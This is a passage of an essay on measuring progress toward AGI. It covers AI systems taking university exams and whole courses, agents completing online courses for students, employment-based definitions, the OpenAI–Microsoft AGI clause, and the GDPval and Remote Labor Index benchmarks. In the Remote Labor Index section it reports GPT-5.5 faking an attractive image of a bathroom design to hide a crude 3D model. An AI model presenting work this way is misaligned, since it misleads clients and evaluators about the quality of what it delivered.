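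### What would count as halfway?

The roadmap lists 14 areas of human ability, including perception, memory, social interaction, planning, learning and emotion. The group proposed using them as a rough measure of progress. If a system does well in several scenarios, on varied tasks covering 25% of the areas, its creators can reasonably claim interesting progress. At 50% they can claim very substantial progress, and at 90% they can say they have almost reached AGI.

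With 14 areas, 50% means seven and 90% means 13. A system that covered every area except learning would reach 93%, but few people would call it almost an AGI. Like Goertzel's measure of breadth, the percentages depend on how the list is divided. If we merged the area for arithmetic and measurement into reasoning, a system that did well in seven areas, including those two, would do well in six of 13, or 46%. Counting the areas equally is a choice of weights, and Goertzel's formula requires one too. Adams and colleagues accept that their list is probably neither necessary nor sufficient for AGI, and describe the percentages as a qualitative guide, not a precise measure.

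A larger difficulty is that progress may not be gradual. If Goertzel and Wigmore are right that an unfinished AGI can do very little, its developers could be close to success while it covers hardly any of the 14 areas, and a big switch statement could cover half of them without bringing anyone closer to AGI. Adams and colleagues also quote Laird and Wray's warning that a design meeting some of their requirements may not be extendable to the rest.

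Goertzel (2008) argues, in a post on testing the intelligence of early systems, that it is easier to recognize a finished AGI than to measure progress toward one. In a 2014 survey of the field, he again suggests that tests of full achievement may be relatively straightforward, such as the Turing test or having a robot graduate from elementary school or university. He calls measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic".

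He is probably right about the comparison, because people who disagree about what being halfway to AGI looks like can still agree on whether a robot has a degree. But "relatively straightforward" is optimistic for the Turing test, since two teams have reached opposite verdicts on it. People could also agree that a robot has graduated and still disagree about whether it is generally intelligent.

A reader of the 2011 post, Tom Michael, compared the problem of partial progress to his work assessing people with brain injuries. Tests can reliably show that a patient has trouble planning, but planning depends on several mental processes, and it is very hard to tell which one is damaged. Simpler tasks would help isolate each process, but in AI, simpler tasks are the ones that narrow programs can most easily do. Goertzel replied that researchers can at least look inside an AI system, adjust it slightly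 and watch what happens.

Google DeepMind's more recent framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, starts from a similar list of human abilities. It criticizes existing tests because they still do not cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. Better coverage and human scores would make it easier to see what a system can do now, but would not show how much work remains if progress is as uneven as Goertzel and Wigmore suspect.

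## AI systems on real university courses

In 2007, nobody could test Goertzel's example, because no program could write a passable essay on any subject a lecturer set. That changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Lecturers soon began giving it their own exams and homework, mostly because they worried about cheating. They were using the goal and environment that Goertzel had named, though they did not set out to test for AGI.

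In an ideal trial, a university would enroll the system in a degree, give it the same website and deadlines as its classmates, and make sure nobody helped it. The markers would not know which student was the machine. Each study so far has met only some of these conditions.

### Exams and assignments

Many of the first results were poor. According to *A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024), ChatGPT scored 20 out of 100 in a course on solid mechanics and 27 out of 100 on an exam in hydraulic engineering. Deshpande and Szefer (2023), in *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course*, found that it could not pass the course, largely because it could not read or draw diagrams. Other lecturers got better results that year. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023) mentions a narrow pass in physics and a B- in functional programming.

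In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading submitted work by GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to the real exams for a psychology degree. *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) describes how the university set up accounts for 33 fictional students. The researchers used these accounts to submit 63 papers in five modules, while real students submitted 1,134. Academic staff and trained PhD students marked the papers anonymously and did not know about the study.

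All five were take-home exams, in which students could use books and the internet. Three asked for four short answers within two and a half hours, and two asked for a 1,500-word essay within eight hours. On average, GPT-4's papers scored about five percentage points higher than the real students' papers, or just over half a degree class. The markers raised concerns about four of GPT-4's 63 papers, and the researchers left those four out of the grade comparison.

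Scarfe and colleagues also estimated how often GPT-4's papers in a module would beat the same number of real students' papers picked at random. Their overall figure is 83.4%. In four modules GPT-4 would win almost every time, but in the only final-year module it would win 19% of the time. GPT-4 may do worse on advanced work, but that module had only three GPT-4 papers, and the researchers are cautious about drawing conclusions from them.

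The researchers gave GPT-4 some help. They pasted in each question, asked for more text when an essay was too short, joined the pieces together and deleted any lists of references. For one exam question, students had to find a well-designed object, supply a picture of it and explain why the design was good. The researchers chose a revolving door and found the picture, so GPT-4 only had to write the explanation, although choosing a suitable object was arguably part of the question.

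Scarfe and colleagues think it very likely that some of the real students in the comparison group also used ChatGPT. If so, GPT-4's lead was partly over students using the same kind of tool, and we can't tell how it would have compared with students working alone.

*Could ChatGPT get an Engineering Degree?* (Borges, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) covered far more subjects, but less realistically. The researchers collected 5,579 questions from past exams, assignments and exercises in 50 science and engineering courses at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland. They put every question to GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 in eight different ways. Some prompts asked only for the answer, while others told the model to reason step by step or to criticize its first attempt. When the most common of the eight answers was counted, GPT-4 got 65.8% of the questions right and GPT-3.5 got 52.2%.

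At least one of GPT-4's eight answers was right for 85.1% of the questions. This figure is a poor guide to the grade GPT-4 would get, because a student can hand in only one answer. Eight random guesses at a question with four options would include the right answer 90% of the time. The 85.1% figure matters if a student knows enough to pick the right answer from a list, but then it measures what the student and GPT-4 can do together.

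Software marked the multiple-choice questions, which made up 62% of the total. GPT-4 marked the rest, including its own answers. To check its marking, 28 members of the teaching staff marked 3,732 answers without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4's marks were only 2.75 points higher on average, but in one course the two sets of marks differed by 26 points. When a person had marked an answer "incorrect", GPT-4 chose "mostly incorrect" 74% of the time, which was worth a third of a point instead of zero.

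Borges and colleagues had to discard about 57% of the material they first collected. They left out questions with diagrams, figures or graphs, as well as laboratory work and projects, so their results cover only the part of an engineering education that can be assessed through text alone.

Models have improved greatly since then. In August 2026, a committee of faculty, students and staff at MIT (2026) concluded that AI can already give credible solutions and reasonable responses to "almost any written assignment in our undergraduate curriculum", including proofs, essays and code. We cannot infer from this what grades AI would get, since a reasonable response might earn an A or a C.

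The committee based its report on five months of meetings, research and consultation. Its claim about assignments is a judgment, not the result of a marked trial, although the members included professors who set and mark this kind of work. The claim covers only written assignments. The committee thought courses built around laboratories, projects or performance might need much less adjustment.

### A whole course

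In *The Lazy Student's Dream* (Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik, 2025), ChatGPT received a grade for an entire semester's work. The study gave it about 115 pieces of work from a third-year aerospace course that the University of Illinois taught in the fall of 2024. The course covered control systems, such as those that keep an aircraft steady, and had 92 homework questions, two midterm exams, three programming projects and a final.

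The researchers used the free version of ChatGPT, which they identify as GPT-4, and imitated a student who wanted to do as little work as possible. They entered questions as screenshots, as retyped text, or as text preceded by the relevant lecture notes. They often let ChatGPT try again, using the feedback that the homework software also gives human students. They ran each question three times and copied the answers without correcting them. ChatGPT did best with the lecture notes and finished with 82.24%, a B. The class average was 84.99%, also a B.

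| Part of the course | Weight | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework | 20% | 90.4% | 91.4% |
| Exams | 50% | 89.7% | 84.8% |
| Projects | 30% | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Whole course | 100% | 82.2% | 85.0% |

The weights in the table are inferred, but they are the only ones that turn the three scores in each column into the published totals. They also determine whether ChatGPT beats the class average. It would have won by 87.3% to 85.8% if exams had counted for 70% and projects for 10%, but lost by 77.2% to 84.2% if exams had counted for 30% and projects for 50%. Goertzel's 2010 formula leaves such weights to the user, and here the university had chosen them for its own reasons before any AI system took the course.

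The final's automatically marked questions were homework questions with new details, and ChatGPT scored 97.4% on them. Its written questions were mostly midterm problems with small changes, and ChatGPT scored 86.5% on those. The paper describes no blinding of the people who marked the written exams and projects, and its authors had developed the course's question bank. At Reading, by contrast, the markers had no reason to treat GPT-4's papers differently.

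ChatGPT struggled most with the projects. Its code usually did the basic job but handled errors badly, and the parts did not fit together well. Its reports included suspiciously precise numbers without justification and used advanced ideas the course did not cover. This finding may be out of date. In 2026, the MIT committee thought it reasonable to expect students with AI coding tools to build software of nearly professional quality in one term. But those students direct the tools and check the results, so this doesn't show that AI would now get an A on the Illinois projects by itself.

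ChatGPT also never used the course website. The researchers found each assignment, copied it into the chat window and submitted the answer, so they handled much of what Goertzel meant by the environment. Language models that control a browser or a whole computer, which software companies now call *agents*, can do these steps themselves.

CVC's *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), a November white paper for California's community colleges, warned that agents could log in to Canvas, a widely used course platform, and find and complete assignments. Educators had already tried this. In a demonstration by David Wiley, described in University of Missouri System's *AI Agents*, OpenAI's agent logged in to Canvas, checked the to-do list, took a quiz and wrote a short assignment. Mills, in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces*, reports that when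 she let the AI browser Comet into a free Canvas account, it "jumped right into completing quizzes". These demonstrations show that agents can navigate a course website, but not what grade they would get for a semester's work.

404 Media's *What's the Point of School When AI Can Do Your Homework?* brought wide attention to a tool called Einstein in February 2026. According to its website, Einstein would log in to Canvas every day, watch the lectures, write the papers, join the discussions and hand in the homework. Futurism's *AI-bert Einstein* cautioned that it was unclear whether the company's claims were true, and the National Education Policy Center's *Secret Agent Man* dismissed the tool altogether.

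Einstein did at least some of what its maker claimed. A journalist enrolled in a free online course in introductory statistics and let the tool take it. In less than an hour, Einstein completed all eight modules and seven quizzes with a perfect score.

However, it took one of the quizzes 15 times, and retakes can make a perfect score very easy to get. Suppose every question on a quiz has four options, the questions stay the same, and the website shows which answers were wrong. A program that understands nothing can choose the first option for every question, then the second wherever the first was wrong, and so on. It will have a perfect score by the fourth attempt. Einstein probably did better than that on most of the quizzes, but we can't tell how much better from the final score.

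Seven quizzes in a free course also don't test the claims about papers and discussions. Nobody had much time to test them, because Einstein disappeared within a week, according to the online-learning specialist Stephen Downes. He says an educator who tried Einstein found that it was a wrapper around OpenClaw, an open-source agent. Watkins, in *Einstein & The Rise of Nuisance Tech*, calls OpenClaw "often very erratic", which would be a serious problem for a tool that has to work reliably for 15 weeks.

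By August 2026, students were handing entire online courses over to AI agents, Dana Goldstein and Alan Blinder reported in the New York Times. Digital Trends, which summarizes their report, says that agents can follow an instruction as simple as "log in and complete my quiz", and can also watch lectures, write papers and talk to classmates. The Times asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly to write papers for a student, and none refused.

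The Indian Express's *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students* is good evidence that students use agents in real courses and that the companies do little to stop them, but it is weaker evidence of how well the agents do. The instructors in the article mostly describe work that made them suspicious, such as a very polished paper full of sources that nobody had asked for. They only notice work that looks odd, and they usually can't prove who wrote it. To find out what an agent can do alone, someone would have to enroll one openly, record any help it received and publish its grades.

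### A degree

None of these studies and news reports documents an AI system earning a degree, but that doesn't prove it has never happened. If a student secretly had an agent do all the work for an online degree, the diploma would be in the student's name, and neither the student nor the university would be likely to disclose the agent's role.

The closest evidence is an estimate by Borges and colleagues, who grouped their questions by degree program and calculated how many courses GPT-4 would pass at different pass marks. The table gives the results for five of their nine programs.

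| Program | Courses passed at 50% | At 60% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, first year | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Physics, bachelor's | 100% | 56% | 33% |
| Computer science, bachelor's | 92% | 67% | 50% |
| Computer science, master's | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| Physics, online | 100% | 64% | 27% |

GPT-4 would pass every physics course in the sample if the pass mark were 50%, but it would fail almost half of those in the bachelor's program if the pass mark were 60%. Many of its scores were therefore between 50% and 60%, where small differences in marking decide whether it passes.

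Marking rules can greatly change a system's score on a multiple-choice exam. Borges and colleagues did not deduct points for wrong answers, but some EPFL courses do. If a system answers every question on a four-option exam and gets 65% right, deducting a third of a point for each wrong answer, so that random guessing earns nothing on average, lowers its score to about 53%. The system could recover some of those points by leaving questions blank, but only if it could tell which of its answers were likely to be wrong.

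Earning a degree is also much harder than passing most of its courses. If a system has a 90% chance of passing each of 30 required courses, and the results are independent, it has only a 4% chance of passing them all the first time. With one retake for each course, its chance rises to 74%.

The results wouldn't be independent in practice, because GPT-4 did consistently worse in courses with a lot of mathematical derivations and would probably fail the same course again. The sample also covered only a third to two thirds of each program's required courses, and it included no projects or laboratory work. The estimate is good evidence that GPT-4 could have earned many of the credits for a degree if someone entered the questions, but not that it could have graduated.

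These results are for a 2023 model. Given the MIT committee's conclusions about written assignments, a current model would probably pass far more of the written courses. Laboratories and supervised exams would remain obstacles, because writing better answers is not enough to overcome them.

### What a good grade shows about a machine

GPT-4 got good grades in take-home psychology exams, but few people concluded that it was an AGI. Goertzel himself still thought the models of 2023 were narrow. Five modules at one university are arguably too small a part of the class he named. Validity is also a problem, because a grade may not show the same thing about a machine as about a student.

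In 2007, Zahn worried that a test of this kind would be unfair to someone with too little schooling. The opposite worry applies to language models, which may already have been trained on several textbooks on the subject. A student might score 20% on the final exam on the first day of term and 85% at the end, while a language model scores 83% on the first day and 85% at the end. They get the same grade, but only the student learned much during the course.

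The Illinois results suggest that ChatGPT was in roughly this position, and that most of its B came from what it could do before the semester started. Adding the relevant lecture notes raised its scores by only one or two points on every type of work, compared with further attempts at the same kind of question without them. On the final, giving it the solutions to very similar midterm problems made almost no difference, and the researchers conclude that it was bad at using related solutions.

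Prior knowledge is less useful when a course depends on its own readings. In a course on sustainability, one of ChatGPT's answers earned 12 points out of 30. The marker thought it read like the work of a student who hadn't done any of the reading but had once taken a general ethics course. To measure learning, lecturers could give an AI system the same test before and after such a course. This matters most to people who define intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. An employer may not care when the system learned statistics, as long as it knows the subject now.

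A high grade also means little if nearly everyone gets one. The average student in the Illinois course scored 85%, so a B did not distinguish ChatGPT from an ordinary member of the class. The 90% score on the exams is more informative alongside the class average, which was five points lower. Reading provides a better comparison because its markers graded AI and student papers in the same batch. There is no such comparison for Einstein's perfect score in statistics.

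Human help makes a grade harder to interpret, though in the Illinois study some kinds of help seem to have mattered less than one might expect. Given only a screenshot and a single attempt, ChatGPT scored 83.0% on the written part of the final. Retyped questions, further attempts and lecture notes together added only 3.5 points. The researchers helped much more by deciding what ChatGPT should work on and when, and by making sure that it handed everything in. This help is easy to overlook because it isn't in the table, but a person who could solve every problem and never remembered a deadline would fail the course. Agents have to manage this themselves, so their grades would be more informative than ChatGPT's B if someone measured them properly.

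Kathryn Kysar, one of the instructors featured in The Indian Express, now requires in-person midterms and finals in some of her online classes. The MIT committee recommends oral exams and conversations in class, and thinks in-person exams are usually better than software that locks down a student's computer. An agent that exists only online cannot attend these exams or conversations. If it took the Illinois course, got ChatGPT's marks for homework and projects, and scored zero on the exams because it could not attend them, it would finish with 37%.

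That would be a failing grade, but it would not measure the agent's knowledge of control systems. It would be fairer to run the model on a computer with no internet connection and have an invigilator enter the questions exactly as written. This would prevent web searches and secret help from people. The exam still would not be "closed-book" in the usual sense, because the model would retain much of what it had read in training.

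The changes in supervision also change Goertzel's class over time. An online university that introduces oral exams by video is a harder environment for a machine than one that relies on quizzes, though both would be called online universities. The same system could therefore satisfy the definition one year and fail it the next, so anyone who uses the definition would have to say which courses count and when.

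The hardest question is whether a machine's grades predict its other abilities as well as a person's do, and even a fair, supervised exam does not answer it. A student who finishes a course has turned up and done the work for several months, which suggests that she would do the same in a job. An agent that finishes the course in under an hour has not shown this persistence.

ChatGPT's results at Illinois suggest that its abilities are less closely correlated than people's. It scored 25 points lower on the projects than on the exams, while the class averages differed by only four points. An employer who saw only its exam results would have expected much better projects. Some individual students may have had equally large gaps, but the published figures do not show how many. At EPFL, researchers compared GPT-4 with students on 197 questions. GPT-4 usually did well on the questions that students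 did well on, but it failed some that most students could handle, typically ones that required derivations and long calculations.

The grades are good evidence that the model can answer a wide range of written questions. The EPFL courses ranged from physics and biology to software engineering, and a single model reached 50% in most of them without anyone writing a separate program for each. Goertzel's opponents in 2007 could not have got that breadth from a collection of hand-coded routines. The grades are much weaker evidence that the model has the abilities that usually accompany good grades in people.

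Researchers could measure how well grades predict an AI system's practical work by giving many different systems both a course and practical work in the same subject. If the systems with the best grades also did the best work, grades would have some predictive value for machines, though perhaps less than for people. Until someone does this, a company that wants to know whether a system can analyze its sales figures will learn more by testing it on last year's figures than by looking at its grade in statistics.

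## Paid work as the class of goals

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed judging whether a machine has human-level intelligence by whether it can do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. His article *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* suggests replacing the Turing test with this "employment test".

### The employment test

Paid work is a far wider class of goals than Goertzel's. Lecture slides by Nilsson list convention planners, housekeeping cleaners, receptionists, financial examiners and computer programmers among the jobs for the test. The coffee test is a special case, since people are paid to serve coffee.

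MIRI's article on defining AGI points out that Nilsson changed his test partway through. At first, programs had to be able to do people's jobs. Later he required only that we be able to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone had done so. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as buggy-whip making did.

The change makes sense because employers may have other reasons to keep people. Patients might insist on a human nurse even if a robot were just as good, and we could learn nothing about the robot's ability from that preference. But a capability is harder to observe than a layoff. We can count how many receptionists have lost their jobs from the right statistics, but finding out whether a program *could* replace them takes a test, and Nilsson did not say what the test would be.

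He had firmer views on how to build the machine. In a passage that Adams and colleagues quote, he argued for automating work with "general-purpose, educable systems" that can learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than with special-purpose systems. The general-purpose systems would start with a minimal, though still extensive, set of built-in abilities, including the ability to improve through learning.

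This is advice to researchers, but a system built without following it could still pass the employment test. A switch statement with 800 separate programs could pass a test on 800 jobs. If 20 new jobs appeared the following year, someone would have to write 20 more programs, while an educable system could learn the new jobs as people do.

### Vocational exams

In the 2013 MIRI article, Luke Muehlhauser suggested making the employment test operational by drawing up an official list of economically important jobs and preparing a vocational exam for each. One model was the American commercial driver's license, which requires a written exam and a driving exam.

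Muehlhauser conceded that this was a bit "unfair", because he doubted that any single person could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. If there were 800 jobs and each took two years to learn, a person would need 1,600 years. But he added that many unusually skilled people could probably pass nearly all the exams if they had a lifetime to train for each one. An AGI would have a near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, so it could presumably train itself much faster.

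His reply is reasonable, but it relies on how quickly the machine learns, which the exams don't measure. A system that learned plumbing last week would get the same marks as one whose makers spent ten years programming it to do plumbing. An examiner who cared about the difference could pick ten jobs at random and give the system the manuals and practice that a human trainee gets. This test would be closer to Nilsson's idea of an educable system and would not require anyone to master 800 jobs.

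Validity is a problem here, as it was with grades. The computer scientist Ernest Davis warns that tests made for people can give misleading results for AI. A driving test can be short because the examiner assumes any human candidate knows what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. A machine might pass the same test without knowing this.

### OpenAI's definition and the Microsoft contract

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Like Nilsson's definition, this covers most paid work rather than all of it. But OpenAI requires the systems to outperform people, while Nilsson requires only that they be able to replace them.

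It is unclear whether "most" should be measured by workers or by pay, and the choice can determine whether a system counts as an AGI. Suppose an economy has 60 cleaners who earn $30,000 each and 40 engineers who earn $100,000 each. A system that outperforms every engineer but can't clean does the work of only 40% of the workers, but those workers earn $4 million of the $5.8 million total, or 69%.

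For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, one of its largest shareholders, had an AGI clause. If OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI, Microsoft could lose some of its rights to OpenAI's models and products, as Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) explains. In December 2024, The Information reported that the companies had agreed to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits.

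A definition based on profit would be much easier to apply than the Charter's, but profit is a poor measure of what a system can do. A narrow program that excelled at choosing advertisements might earn $100 billion. A system that could do every job might earn almost nothing if three rival companies had equally good systems and competition pushed prices down to the cost of electricity.

The companies have since dropped the idea. In October 2025, they agreed that Microsoft would keep important rights to OpenAI's technology until 2032, and they left the declaration of AGI to an independent panel. On April 27, 2026, they removed both the clause and the panel. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue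 through 2030, up to a cap, and can sell its products through any cloud provider. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reported another revision in late July, but the main change he describes, the end of Microsoft's exclusive access, was already in the April terms.

Exame notes that Microsoft no longer has to depend on an abstract definition of AGI that is hard to prove. With billions of dollars at stake, Microsoft and OpenAI preferred a fixed date.

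### GDPval

OpenAI has also tried to measure paid work directly. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. Within each sector, they looked for the occupations that earn the most in total wages among those done mainly on a computer, meaning that at least 60% of an occupation's tasks were digital after weighting for importance and frequency. They used GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, to classify tasks as digital or not.

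This produced 44 occupations, whose workers earn about $3 trillion a year in total. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, based on their own work, for a total of 1,320. Each task consists of a request, usually with some files, and the document or other product that a professional made in response. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quote for medical equipment as a spreadsheet. A task takes a professional about seven hours on average.

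For the main results, the researchers used 220 of the tasks. Experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. Grading one comparison took more than an hour. The experts could sometimes guess which work came from a machine, because OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

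The best model in the first round was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated its work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, close to parity with people who had been doing the job for years. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result in which a competitor came first.

This did not mean that a model could take over half of the work, because an expert would still have to check each result and do the task herself if the result wasn't good enough. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but checking a result took an expert 109 minutes on average. When Patwardhan and colleagues included the time for checking and redoing tasks, GPT-5 made the expert only 1.12 times as fast as she was without it.

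Scores on the benchmark rose quickly. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) gives a top score of 74% in February 2026, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI has since developed an internal second version of the benchmark with longer assignments. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in November GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor on the second version. This gain can't be added to the 74% because the tasks are new.

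### The Remote Labor Index

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), mostly from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, bought projects that freelancers had already completed. Most of the projects came from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs.

Upwork divides its work into 64 categories. The researchers removed categories that require physical labor, take a long time to judge, or are difficult to evaluate in a web browser. They also excluded projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team. The final set has 240 projects from 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The average project took the freelancer 29 hours and cost $633, although half cost $200 or less.

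The AI system gets the brief and the client's files and must produce everything the client ordered. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's. The system passes a project if a majority think that its work satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects that the system passes.

Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. High agreement is easy to reach when almost every project fails. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers expect agreement to fall as AI work improves.

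In the first results, Manus, an AI agent from a startup, had the highest automation rate, at 2.5%. Many of the failures were basic. About 36% of the pieces of work were incomplete and 18% had corrupted files. One common failure was a video far shorter than the client had asked for, such as eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

Manus completed projects worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%. Counting dollars instead of projects reverses the order of Grok 4 and GPT-5. Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's were worth $1,180 and Grok 4's were worth $858. The choice of weights matters here, as it does in Goertzel's formula, even though every project has a real price.

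By mid-2026, the best score was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Fable 5. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Some of the increase probably comes from a better *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and provides its tools. According to Brand and Burnham, the first systems had one hour for each project and little of the relevant software. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticized the work before they handed it in. This is a fair way to test what AI can do, since employers would also use the best harness they could get, but it makes it hard to tell how much the models themselves have improved.

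The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, which gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from the human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom. It used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the design, but the actual 3D model was crude and had no textures. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software, which is still difficult for AI systems.

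### Why the scores are so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Professionals write them | Freelancers sell finished projects |
| Size | 1,320 tasks in 44 occupations | 240 projects in 23 categories |
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, video, audio, designs |
| Passing | Expert rates the AI's work as good or better | Reasonable client would accept it |
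| Best first score | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| Best later score | 74% (February 2026) | 15.8% (mid-2026) |

The gap remains within a single model's results. GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval and, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, 2.5% on the freelance projects. It ran at a lower reasoning setting on the projects, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 70 points.

Task length alone doesn't seem to explain the gap in scores. The freelance projects take people four times as long as GDPval's tasks, and GDPval scores fall as tasks get longer. But the Center for AI Safety found no such pattern on the freelance projects, where the newer models did at least as well on long projects as on short ones. For example, a professional can quickly transcribe some music that a model can't transcribe at all, while a model can make some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand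 and Burnham also review a third test, APEX-Agents, whose tasks in banking, consulting and law take people only about two hours. The top score on that test was 30% in February 2026, far below the top score on GDPval's longer tasks.

Another possibility is that the freelance briefs leave too much out. Windfall Trust's *OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety disagree* calls them underspecified, unlike GDPval's detailed instructions. But Mazeika and colleagues asked the freelancers for briefs and files with enough information to complete the work, and Brand and Burnham find that both tests give the system only what it needs.

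GPT-5 did worse on GDPval when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out context such as where to find the data. APEX-Agents mixes useful files with irrelevant ones, as a real office might, which may be one reason for its lower scores. Its designers also revised the tasks to make them harder for AI. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index may both overstate how well AI would do in an ordinary office job, and the context they provide helps explain why, but it doesn't explain much of the gap between the two benchmarks.

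The kind of file is a better explanation. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, which language models do well. The freelance projects lean heavily toward pictures, sound and 3D objects, partly because the researchers needed work that evaluators could judge by looking or listening. The researchers excluded programming for the back end, the part of a website that visitors never see, because it was hard to judge in a browser. In the first round, the systems did best at writing reports, coding interactive charts, and some audio and image work, which also fits this explanation.

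A freelance project may also require several kinds of files, all of which must be good. A client who orders a new ring design wants a 3D model, a picture in rose gold and another in yellow gold. If a system has a 70% chance of getting each one right, and the chances are independent, it will get all three right only 34% of the time.

The standards for passing also differ. On GDPval, an AI's work can lose to the professional's and still be usable. GPT-5 won 39% of the time. Experts who re-examined its losses rated only about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, and most commonly called them acceptable but worse than the human version. If we treat the other 61% of its work as losses, only about 18% of all its work was unfit for use, so a boss who would take anything usable might accept 82%. GDPval used the stricter rule here, so the standard for passing can't explain its higher scores.

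Partial credit further widens the gap between a model's score and the share of its work that an employer would accept, because a report can earn two thirds of the points and still be unfit to publish. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on work that staff at the research institute Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. GPT-6 Astra, which prompted claims in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1, each averaging 65% of the available points. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees.

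### Is paid work less arbitrary than a university?

Paid work has a clear advantage over university grades because a test can consist of the work itself. It also covers more of what people do, although GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out physical work, so neither would measure whether a system could do the job of Nilsson's housekeeping cleaner.

AI researchers did not choose what people will pay for, just as they did not design university courses. But pay is a strange way to decide which tasks count towards intelligence. Looking after an elderly man counts if a nurse does it, but not if his daughter does the same things unpaid. The list of occupations also depends on the country, since GDPval's come from American wages and a poorer country with more farmers would produce a different list.

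Automation also changes the value of the work. Suppose an economy has only translators, who earn $60 billion a year in total, and plumbers, who earn $40 billion. A system that outperforms every translator but can't do plumbing does 60% of the economy's work by value, so it meets OpenAI's definition. Competition then cuts the price of translation by 90%. The same translations are now worth $6 billion out of $46 billion, or 13%, so the system no longer meets the definition, although it translates as well as before.

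One could avoid this by fixing the list of jobs and their prices on a particular date, as economists do when they measure inflation with a fixed basket of goods. Mazeika and colleagues do something similar with a measure they call "autoflation". They keep the same 240 projects and calculate how much less the set would cost if clients used AI whenever it could do a project acceptably for less than the freelancer charged. This gives a stable measure, but as the years pass it reflects the economy of 2025 rather than the current one.

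Freelance work may already be changing. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a working paper by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA, who followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from 2021 to March 2026. In the work most exposed to language models, demand fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. Freelancers' education, experience and ratings became less predictive of who got hired, their hourly rates became more predictive, and demand shifted toward cheaper freelancers. The study compares periods before and after ChatGPT, so other changes in the market could explain part of this.

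The boundaries between jobs are also moving. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and took more hours. If a client now wants one person to write the advertisement, generate the pictures and check the AI's output for errors, an exam for copywriters no longer covers the whole job.

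Mazeika and colleagues think a sufficiently capable system could cope with such changes. The calculator replaced people who did arithmetic for a living, but it could not do the jobs they moved on to. An AI that could do all of today's remote work, they argue, would probably have many of the general skills that let people learn new jobs, so it could learn those jobs too. They require that it do today's work "without overfitting", or being tailored to the test, which rules out a big switch statement.

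An examiner could check whether a system can learn a new job by choosing occupations that did not exist when the developers trained it. The system would get the same instructions, practice and feedback as a new human employee, and the examiner would record how long the system and the employee each took to become useful. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give a system a complete request and grade the result, so they test whether it can do the work but not whether it could learn a new job.

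## ARC-AGI-3: environments the system has not seen

Developers can prepare a system for universities and workplaces because these settings are familiar, so a good result may partly reflect that preparation. The strongest rival approach defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns and tests it in environments where preparation should not help.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

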